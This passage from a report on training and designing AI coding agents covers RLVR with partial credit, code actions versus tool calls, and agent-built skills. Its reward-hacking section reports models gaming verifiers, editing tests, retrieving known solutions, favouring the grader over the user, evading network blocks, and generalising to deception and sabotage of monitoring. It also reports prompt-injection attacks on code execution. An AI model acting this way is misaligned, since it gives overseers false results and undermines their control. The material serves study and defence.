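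DeepSeek dropped any of its synthetic tasks that the model failed in all 100 attempts. Mehta and colleagues kept hard tasks useful by giving partial credit.

### Surge AI's experiment

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data, and their October 2026 experiment used tasks from the company's own collections. A good result also serves as advertising for Surge, so the details of the experiment matter more than usual.

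Researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change an existing repository, and the result was graded with hidden fail-to-pass tests and with pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. In the other 700, the agent had to produce something in a working environment, and a hidden verifier scored the final state on several criteria.

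The reward was the fraction of new checks (fail-to-pass tests or verifier criteria) that the attempt passed, but it dropped to zero if any pass-to-pass test failed. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 new checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but failed one of 100 pass-to-pass tests scored zero. Without the drop to zero, a model could learn to add new features while breaking old ones.

Partial credit lets the model learn from the better attempts even when all of them fail. Suppose none of eight attempts meets all 12 checks. Two meet nine, three meet six, two meet three, and one breaks something that used to work. Under a pass/fail reward, all eight score zero and the group has no effect on training. Under Surge's reward, the advantages for these four outcomes are about +1.29, +0.26, −0.77 and −1.81, in that order.

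The model went through the tasks about once, for some 14,000 rollouts. Surge trained only an adapter, a comparatively small set of numbers added to the model, and left the model's original numbers unchanged. It then compared the model with and without the adapter on six coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | 0.059 |
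| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 0.089 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, three of the six gains could be due to chance. The largest gain, 20 points on SWE-Marathon, comes from four extra tasks out of 20. Pooling the benchmarks gives stronger evidence. Surge counted Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one benchmark. Across the resulting five, the average gain was about seven points, with a p-value below 0.001.

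Surge ran each benchmark once per model and took two of the "before" scores from public results. Using the public score made the DeepSWE gain look smaller, because the untrained model scored only 26.5% in Surge's own run. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had no such run to compare.

The gains don't seem to come from practising the format of one benchmark. Surge had collected its tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest Terminal-Bench versions came out, and it found no overlap with any of the six benchmarks. SWE-Marathon asks for complete systems that take hours to build, and none of the training tasks resembled that. On SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model also worked in a harness it hadn't trained with.

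Before training, the model usually failed narrowly. The median of its 83 failed DeepSWE runs still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task listed 20 requirements, and the model met nearly all of them but defined two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put both functions in the right place and passed all 137. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor with no reference program to test it against, so it first wrote a compressor and used that to make test files. It also took fewer steps after training, with the median DeepSWE attempt falling from 150 to 98.

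Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than it learned new facts about software. They trace each habit to a feature of the tasks. Hidden tests, for example, reward a model for testing its own work thoroughly. This is plausible, but they mostly read attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved, where its habits were bound to look good. They also report no comparison run that used pass/fail rewards or another company's tasks. The experiment is decent evidence that the training as a whole helped on other coding work, but it doesn't show how much partial credit and the expert-written tasks each contributed.

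### Passing the verifier without doing the task

A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the verifier without doing the task. For example, if a median function is tested on only three lists, a program could pass by recognising those lists and returning the expected answers. In real projects, agents have tailored code to visible tests, changed the tests, or looked up a published solution.

The advantage formula does not depend on how a rollout passed. A cheating rollout gets the largest advantage when all the honest ones fail. For example, if seven honest rollouts fail a very hard task and an eighth passes by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. The problem is worst when faulty tests reject every correct solution, because then only a cheating rollout can pass. NIST, the US standards agency, tells developers to design training tasks carefully for this reason.

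A model may also learn to pursue what it believes the grader rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested o3 on cases where the user's instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over the user's instructions.

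Rogero's review, written for MIRI, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, includes some very high rates of cheating. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt, and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, the company behind the coding tool Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution.

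Broader samples show lower cheating rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and its reported results imply an exploit rate of about 6.5%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming, because the tests are hacking exercises that count any step outside the permitted scope as cheating.

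The newest comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. Gray Swan tested 20 models and measured how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, adds the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
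|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary so widely that a high rate can't simply be a result of an agent's capability. AISI reached a similar view from its own tests, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that cheating is "substantially shaped by" how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability". Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Of those in Rogero's review, two found that they mostly do and one found the opposite.

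However, a model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may cheat more on harder ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was less likely to succeed.

### Does cheating spread?

When a model learns to cheat on programming tasks, harmful effects can transfer to its behaviour elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

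Cheating can also spread between agents when no training takes place. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

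Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The models themselves hadn't changed, so the difference came from their context windows. If a company runs many agents on shared files, detecting a cheat isn't enough if the other agents can still read it.

### Countermeasures

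Most developers start by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach, as Surge and Luo et al. did, because a model can't tailor its code to tests it never sees. This fails if the agent can find the tests or a published solution, so developers also have to block access to both. Simple hardening of this sort cut the exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some routes to GitHub during training, its agents tried to get around the block, according to Rogero.

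Other methods are meant to detect cheating after it has happened. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put agents in an environment where it was easy to cheat on programming problems. A language model judge was very good at spotting the clear cases, and extra held-out tests added little. Because judges can also be wrong, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them, so a program can count the cheats.

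Models often reveal in their written reasoning that they are cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, frequently one that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Developers can therefore monitor the reasoning, but Rogero warns that including the monitor's output in the reward can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Asking the model afterwards isn't reliable either, since models in AISI's experiments described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

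A more counterintuitive remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the verifier is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but this seems less likely to lead to deception or sabotage because the model is following instructions when it cheats. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that researchers have found gaps in it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour.

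### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues for the second view. Yue and colleagues argue that much of the gain on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce some of the time before RLVR.

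A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model will seem to a user to have learned the task, though it could already solve it sometimes before training. Pass/fail rewards also can't reinforce a success that never occurs, because a group of eight failed attempts has no effect. DeepSeek's filter fits this view, since it keeps only tasks that the model can solve at least once in 100 tries.

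But training consists of many updates, each of which changes what the model is likely to try next. Later rollouts can combine steps in ways that the original model almost never would have. Partial credit helps because an attempt that passes nine of 12 checks can be a step towards one that passes them all. Mehta and colleagues also cite Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning carried over to unseen variants of a task, while training on worked examples led to memorisation. This shows that models learn more than stored answers from reinforcement learning, though a model could also generalise an ability it already had.

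For long tasks, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to go right, and the steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about one attempt in 70,000. If training raises that rate to 98%, the model will finish 36% of attempts, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step.

Surge's results mostly look like this sort of improvement, because the untrained model tended to fail narrowly. The result most likely to reflect a new ability is on Terminal-Bench 4, where the model solved none of the 66 tasks before training and five afterwards. But it had only one attempt at each task, and a model with a 1% chance on every task would score zero about half the time. A few hundred more attempts by the untrained model at those five tasks would help show whether it could already solve them,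 but Surge hasn't reported any.

Which view is right may matter little for fixing bugs, but it affects how much practice on code could help an agent with other work. If RLVR mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it knows, then practice on repositories might teach an agent to check a draft tax return against every invoice, but the agent would have to learn tax law some other way.

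## Why let an agent act by writing code instead of choosing from fixed tools?

A harness can limit a model to calling fixed tools, or it can also let the model take code actions, in which the model writes a program and the harness runs it. (A code action is technically also a tool call, to a tool that runs any program it receives.) On jobs with many repeated steps or a lot of data, code actions use far fewer tokens, and most recent models are at least as accurate with them as with fixed tools. But a program can do more damage than a single call, and it is harder to review.

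### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to find the overdue invoices among 200 and total them by client. The accounting software has two tools. `list_invoices` returns the invoice numbers, and `get_invoice` returns one invoice with its address, line items and payment details. With tool calls, the model fetches the list, calls `get_invoice` 200 times, reads every invoice, picks out the ones that are unpaid and past their due date, and adds up the amounts itself. With a code action, it writes this:

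```python
from collections import defaultdict
from datetime import date

today = date.today().isoformat()
totals = defaultdict(float)
for number in list_invoices():
    invoice = get_invoice(number)
    if not invoice["paid"] and invoice["due"] < today:
        totals[invoice["client"]] += invoice["amount"]
for client, total in totals.items():
    print(client, round(total, 2))
```

The token counts below are illustrative. They assume 500 tokens per invoice and 12 clients with overdue invoices.

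| Step | Tool calls | Code action |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the list of invoice numbers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Writing the calls, or the script | 8,000 | 130 |
| Reading what comes back | 100,000 | 120 |
| Writing the answer | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 109,120 | 370 |

The table counts each token once. Because the harness sends the whole conversation with every request, an agent that fetched the invoices one at a time would process about 11 million input tokens in all. (Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and many models can make several calls in one response, so the real bill would be lower.)

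Tool calls do badly here partly because the software has no tool for this question. If its developers had included one called `overdue_totals`, a single call would have taken less work than the script. But they can't foresee every question, and the next one may be about clients who have paid late three times since March.

### Why the script is cheaper

The loop and the condition let the model decide once how to treat an invoice, instead of 200 times. The variable `totals` keeps the running sums in the sandbox's memory, outside the context window. The script also passes the output of `list_invoices` straight to `get_invoice`, whereas with tool calls the model has to copy data from one result into the next request. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent takes the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce.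 With tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes in copying it.

An agent that writes code can use existing libraries, so developers have fewer tools to build. The script gets today's date from one of Python's own libraries, and an agent can use other libraries to read spreadsheets or draw charts.

Error messages help the agent correct wrong guesses. If its script looks for a field called `due` but the accounting software names it `due_date`, Python stops the script with an error that `due` doesn't exist. The agent can then print one invoice, which uses 500 tokens, see the right name and run a corrected script.

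Models' training data also contains far more code than tool calls. In *Code Mode* (September 2025), Kenton Varda and Sunil Pai of the cloud company Cloudflare argue that this makes models better at writing code than at calling tools. They explain that a model marks a tool call with special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text, so it can learn them only from examples its developers made up, whereas its training data includes real programs from millions of open-source projects. However, developers can train a model on more tool calls, and the earliest careful comparison suggests that some had already done so.

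### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares agents that act by writing Python with agents that write their actions in JSON, the structured format of ordinary tool calls, or in a fixed text pattern. In the paper's method, CodeAct, the model writes every action as a piece of Python. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output or the error to the model, which can then revise its program.

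One experiment allowed only a single call per task, so loops and variables couldn't help, and the result depended mostly on how familiar each model was with the format. For most of the 17 models, code did as well as the other formats or better. JSON did consistently worse with the open-weight models but reasonably well with the closed ones. The researchers suspect that the closed models' developers had trained them specifically to use JSON.

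The other experiment had 82 tasks, in areas such as finance and travel planning, that usually needed several tools. Code had or tied for the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also took fewer turns, averaging 5.5 compared with 7.7. People often cite this result as a gain of "up to 20%", which means percentage points. The weaker models gained much less, and no open-weight model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. The agents had at most ten turns, and code fits more work into each turn, so part of its advantage may come from that limit.

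### Code on top of MCP

MCP lets developers connect an agent to hundreds of tools, and most setups load every tool's definition into the context window before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions for five common services, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens.

Varda and Pai's remedy was to convert the tool definitions into an ordinary programming interface and give the model a single tool, which runs code that uses the interface. This version still put the whole interface into the context window, so it mainly reduced the tokens taken up by results. In November 2025, Anthropic described a version that stores each tool's definition in a file, and the agent opens only the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Matt Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare article, applies the idea to the company's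 whole API, which has more than 2,500 operations. Defining each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare instead offers two tools, which together take about 1,000 tokens. One searches the API's description with code, and the other runs code that calls the API.

These figures are mostly about tool definitions, and an agent can load fewer of those without writing code. Anthropic's tool search finds the three to five tools a request needs and loads only their definitions, which typically saves over 85% of the 55,000 tokens. The agent still calls the tools one by one and reads all the results.

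A coding agent with a shell, however, can take code actions without any of this machinery. Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents, because command-line programs and libraries do the same things more effectively.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer code actions as a feature called programmatic tool calling. In Anthropic's version, Claude writes a Python program that runs in a sandbox. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result. The result goes to the program, and Claude receives only what the program prints at the end.

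Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports much smaller savings on finished tasks than the 98.7% in the earlier example. On a project-management test with 75 tools, calling tools from code cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. In web research, it improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. Writing a program is wasteful when the agent needs only a single lookup. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

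### Independent tests

Researchers without a product to sell have reached similar conclusions, though not for every model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC compared code with JSON calls on 309 tasks, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Eleven models did at least as well with code, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. But the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models did much worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini kept writing the two characters `\n` where their scripts needed a line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Without those three, the average was 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

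Another test measured how many calls a model can make at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when there were up to 70, but it began to leave some out at 72 and never made all 100. With code it made all 100, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls in either format.

Patel and colleagues found that code used fewer tokens only above about 26 calls, because its instructions are longer. But their tools only return the arguments they receive, so a program has almost nothing to filter out. If each call returned a 500-token invoice, code would use fewer tokens after far fewer calls. For the same reason, the tests measure whether a model writes calls correctly but not whether it uses the results well.

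For *Beyond Plain MCP*, the independent researcher Rai (2026) built a simulated company with 42 tools that return data on things like billing, logs and calendars. Rai published the analysis plan before running the 119 test tasks. In the standard code condition, the agent also got a short description of what each tool returns, such as a list of records with certain fields. A follow-up test left these descriptions out.

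| Model | Tool calls | Code, results not described | Code, results described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

With the descriptions, code used 70–90% fewer tokens than tool calls and solved more tasks, though Gemma's gain is small enough to be chance. Without them, two of the three models did much worse with code. A model writing a script has to name the fields of an invoice, for example, before seeing one, whereas a model making tool calls sees each result before using it. Earlier comparisons that left out the descriptions may therefore have underrated code.

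Rai also tried larger sets of tools, on ten tasks with the Qwen model. With 2,000 tools, the definitions alone overflowed the context window, so tool calling failed every time, while code solved nine of the ten. All of Rai's results come from a synthetic company, and the 119 tasks are variations on 21 templates. Rai also wrote the descriptions by hand and tuned them on similar tasks, so other developers may gain less from theirs.

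Coding agents are a special case, because a shell already lets them write programs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single one that runs Python and shell commands. Pass rates changed by less than three points on both computation tasks and SWE-bench repairs. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, the single tool cost 24.6% less for Claude Code on computation and 19.9% less for Codex on repairs. For Claude Code on repairs it cost 14.4% more, though this could be chance. Every file edit had to be written as a Python script, and the extra cost came mainly from tasks on which the agent failed.

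### When the model needs to see the data

The invoice script uses few tokens because the model never reads the invoices, but not reading them is also its main weakness. If one client pays in euros and the others in pounds, the script adds the amounts as if they were in the same currency. If a client has paid half of an invoice, the script may still count the full amount. It may also miss a note saying that a client disputes an invoice. An agent that read all 200 invoices might notice these problems, though it could also miss them in 100,000 tokens of text.

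In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on real MCP servers. Code used fewer tokens and turns than step-by-step tool calls, and its quality was about the same on most tasks. It suited calculations, fixed sequences and jobs where one result leads to many independent lookups. Step-by-step calls sometimes did better on open-ended work with text, such as summarising Wikipedia or Reddit pages, where each result affects what to look for next. Code also scored lower on some tasks involving three servers, typically because the program left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have added when it came up.

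Anthropic and OpenAI give similar advice about when to use code, but they appear to differ on search. Anthropic lists agentic search as a strong fit for code, while OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. The two recommendations are compatible if the model reads results between programs. A program can discard pages that don't mention a company's name, but the model has to read the rest to judge which are reliable.

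### Permissions, rules and records

Fixed tools are easier to control. An agent whose only tool is `get_invoice` can read an invoice but can't delete one. An agent with a shell can do anything its account on the computer allows.

A code action doesn't have to be that powerful, though. Cloudflare's sandbox has no internet access, and a program inside it can reach only the services the developer has connected. Passwords and API keys stay outside the sandbox, where the supervising software adds them to each request, so the program can't leak them. Code can even keep data safer than tool calls do, because a program can pass private data from one service to another without putting it in the model's context window.

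Even in a tight sandbox, code lets an agent do more before anyone checks the results. Suppose the company also has a tool for emailing payment reminders. If the model writes `>` instead of `<`, a script will send a reminder to every client whose invoice isn't due yet, and the model won't see the result until the last email has gone out. With separate tool calls, the model or a person might notice the mistake after the first few emails.

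Companies also build business rules into their tools. A refund tool can reject any amount over £500 without a manager's approval, and the model can't override it. The rule still applies when a program calls the tool, but the agent can bypass it if it can write to the payments database directly. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when it comes from a program.

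A list of tool calls is also a readable record. An accountant who can't program can follow "refund, invoice 118, £40", but a reviewer needs both the code and the data it ran on to work out what a script did. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* warns that organisations with strict compliance rules may need extra audits or manual reviews. Running code also requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which Anthropic describes as significant overhead that direct calls avoid.

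It is less clear how much code adds to the risk of attack. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 kinds of attack on systems that run generated code. The general danger is that untrusted text, including error messages, can influence the next program the agent writes. They demonstrated four attacks, two of which worked only against the code version. Because no single defence stops every attack, they recommend checking programs before they run, isolating them while they run and inspecting the results afterwards. In a pilot by Rai, however, malicious instructions hidden in tool results succeeded less often with code (9.3% of runs) than with tool calls (14.8%), though the difference could be due to chance. The pilot covered only one model and six tasks, so it can't rule out the dangers that Felendler and colleagues describe.

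### Designs that use both

Developers can combine both methods in one agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both let them mark each tool as available for direct calls, calls from a program, or both. In the invoice job, a program could fetch the invoices and calculate the totals, while the reminder tool could be limited to direct calls that need a person's approval. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval.

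OpenAI's sandbox is a compromise. Its programs can use loops, conditions and variables, but they have no network access or general file storage and can't install libraries. A program can total the invoices, but it can't use a library to turn them into a spreadsheet unless the developer supplies a tool for that.

In OpenAI's version, a program that calls an MCP tool can also pause until the user approves the call. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system that has built-in approvals and rollback and lets developers save programs for reuse. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), code is now the default way for agents to reach the company tools that Cloudflare's customers collect in a portal, though administrators can turn it off.

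A harness can log every tool call that a program makes, so that people can audit them later. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has tests that check that these calls are logged under the program that made them, and that a program can't reach a forbidden tool by guessing its name. With such a log, a reviewer of the invoice job would see 201 read-only calls under one script, and each reminder as a separate entry.

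## How does an agent build tools and operate software through code?

The invoice script worked because somebody had already written `get_invoice`. Most software comes without tools made for agents, so a coding agent has to reach it through files, commands, a database, an API, a browser or the screen. If that is awkward, the agent can write a small program to simplify the work and save it for reuse. Saved skills help a lot in some experiments and not at all in others, mostly depending on whether they contain something the model didn't know and whether anyone checked them. Agents have also become much better at using the screen, so they depend less on code to reach software than they did in 2024.

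### Routes into an application

Suppose the accounting software that holds the invoices runs on the user's computer and also has a website. An agent might have any of these routes into it:

| Route | What the agent can observe | What it can change | How it learns that a step failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Any file it may open, if it can decode the format | Any file it may write | An error if the file is missing or locked; damage may show only when the application opens the file |
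| Command-line programs | Whatever the program prints | Whatever the program's commands cover | An error message and an exit code other than zero |
| Database | Any table its account may read | Any rows its account may write | An error if a change breaks the database's rules; a count of zero rows if nothing matched |
| API | The data the provider exposes | The operations the provider offers | A status code such as 403 (not allowed) or 404 (not found) |
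| Browser automation | The text and structure of a web page | Most things the logged-in user can do there | An error if an expected button doesn't appear in time; otherwise, the page's own messages |
| Screen images and clicks | What is visible | Almost anything a person could | Only from the next screenshot |

When a program fails, the agent usually gets an error message automatically, but a click that misses its target returns no such message. If the Save button has moved, the click lands on whatever is there now, and the agent has to notice the mistake in the next screenshot.

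Many desktop applications also describe their controls as text for screen readers and other assistive software. An agent can use this accessibility interface to read a field's value or press a button by name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined it with code and screen control in *Hybrid Computer Use*. A successful press shows only that the application received the instruction, so their system lets the agent wait for a specific result, such as a ticked checkbox. Before each click, the system also checks that the windows are still arranged as they were in the last screenshot.

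A step on any of these routes can fail without producing an error. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, found 581 attempts in which an agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the task's test. The agent had made some check in 569 of them, and in 416 it had read back the saved result. Reading back is still worthwhile, since success fell from 72.3% to 60.3% when Wu and colleagues told agents not to use the commands for inspecting results. Some software makes inspection hard. In the mapping program QGIS, for example, one call sets the angle of a map symbol, but no matching call reads it.

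### A tool for the village hall

Suppose the treasurer of a village hall asks an agent which bookings in March still owe a deposit. The hall uses an online booking system, and the harness has no tool for it. The agent first looks for an installed program or saved skill that could do the job, and finds none. (*EvoSpatial* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, makes this a rule: it writes a new helper only if the existing tools can't do the computation, even in combination.)

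The agent then reads the provider's documentation. A request for bookings must specify a month and include a key, and it returns a list. The agent asks the treasurer, who creates a key that can read bookings but not change them. The agent sends one request and looks at the reply before writing anything else. The reply contains 50 bookings, and the scouts apparently owe a deposit of 2000. The documentation doesn't give a unit, but the hall charges a £20 deposit, so the amounts must be in pence.

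Fifty is a suspiciously round number. The API also has a monthly summary, which gives 63 bookings for March. The agent goes back to the documentation and finds that each reply holds at most 50 bookings, plus the number of the next page if there is one. It writes this client, a small program for talking to the service:

```python
import os
import requests

def bookings(month):
    found, page = [], 1
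    while page:
        reply = requests.get(
            os.environ["HALL_URL"] + "/bookings",
            params={"month": month, "page": page},
            headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["HALL_KEY"]},
            timeout=30,
        )
        reply.raise_for_status()
        data = reply.json()
        found += data["items"]
        page = data["next_page"]
    return found
```

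`raise_for_status` stops the program if the server reports an error, so a refused request can't be mistaken for an empty month. The key is stored outside the script, so the treasurer can share the script without revealing it.

The client returns 63 bookings. The agent adds a function that lists unpaid deposits in pounds, and writes two tests. The first test runs both functions on a saved copy of the replies, with names removed, and checks that the scouts owe £20. The second makes a live request and compares the number of bookings with the monthly summary.

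Finally, the agent saves its work as a skill, a folder containing the script, the tests and a file of instructions named SKILL.md. The instructions explain when to use the script, and note that amounts are in pence and results come in pages of 50. When the treasurer asks about April, the agent starts with an empty context window. The harness at first shows an agent only each skill's name and description, and the agent loads the rest if it seems relevant (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*).

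This client only reads data. If the treasurer later wants the agent to cancel unpaid bookings, the agent will need a key with more rights. The agent should also add a dry run that lists the bookings it would cancel, and fetch each booking afterwards to confirm the cancellation.

### Commands for desktop software

Desktop applications rarely have such a convenient API. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes how an agent can build a set of commands for one. The agent finds the engine behind the graphical interface and the file format the application saves projects in. It writes commands for inspecting a project before commands for changing it, and leaves the final export to the real application. For the image editor GIMP, the tool runs GIMP itself and reports an error if no output file appears. The tests open the exported file and check its contents.

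Tools built this way can lack many of the functions an agent needs. Wu and colleagues compared interfaces on 368 tasks in eight applications, with three attempts per task. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 68.5% of the tasks using the applications' own programming interfaces, but only 17.4% using commands generated by CLI-Anything. Missing commands caused 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything.

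Wu and colleagues' own system, ANIS, queries the running application for its available operations and tests each one. It keeps a command only if its effect remains after saving and reopening the file. With these commands, the agent solved 72.3% of the tasks and used 73% fewer tokens. ANIS can also combine a sequence of commands into a single command if the sequence recurs in at least three requests and serves a common purpose, such as laying out a printed map with its legend and title. Adding ten of these combined commands raised the success rate to 74.5%.

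Building the basic commands took between 17 and 36 hours per application, so it makes sense only for software that agents will use often. Agents also did worse with the commands in two of the eight applications. In FreeCAD, a design program, success fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because many operations require earlier steps that aren't shown in the application.

### From Minecraft programs to skill folders

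Agents were writing their own tools before today's coding agents existed. Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote a short program for each new ability and stored the ones that worked. It later found them by their descriptions and combined them into more complex programs. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, also from 2023, an expensive model wrote and tested a Python function for one type of problem, and a cheaper model then used it to solve more problems of that type.

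Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in 2025. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and worked examples. Anyone can publish a skill. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one website listed more than 1.55 million skills in September 2026.

With so many skills around, some researchers have turned to finding and fixing the bad ones. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, train an agent with reinforcement learning and revise its library as they go. (Their skills are written principles, not programs.) Whenever the agent uses a skill, the system records whether the attempt succeeded. It then ranks skills for review by

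(1 − p) × (1 − 0.5^(n/h)),

where p is the skill's recent success rate, n is the number of times the agent has used it, and h is a constant. The second factor keeps a skill from ranking high after one unlucky attempt. If h is 10, a skill with a 30% success rate scores 0.05 after one use and 0.61 after 30. Another model reviews the highest-scoring skills and rewrites them if necessary.

On AppWorld, a test of tasks across everyday apps, a small model trained this way succeeded 44.6% of the time. Without the tracking it succeeded 36.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 34.5% it reached with no library. One weakness of the formula is that a sound skill will look bad if the agent uses it only on hard tasks.

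### Do saved skills help?

Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skills, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. However, the conditions were favourable, because each task came with skills chosen for it and the organisers had rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

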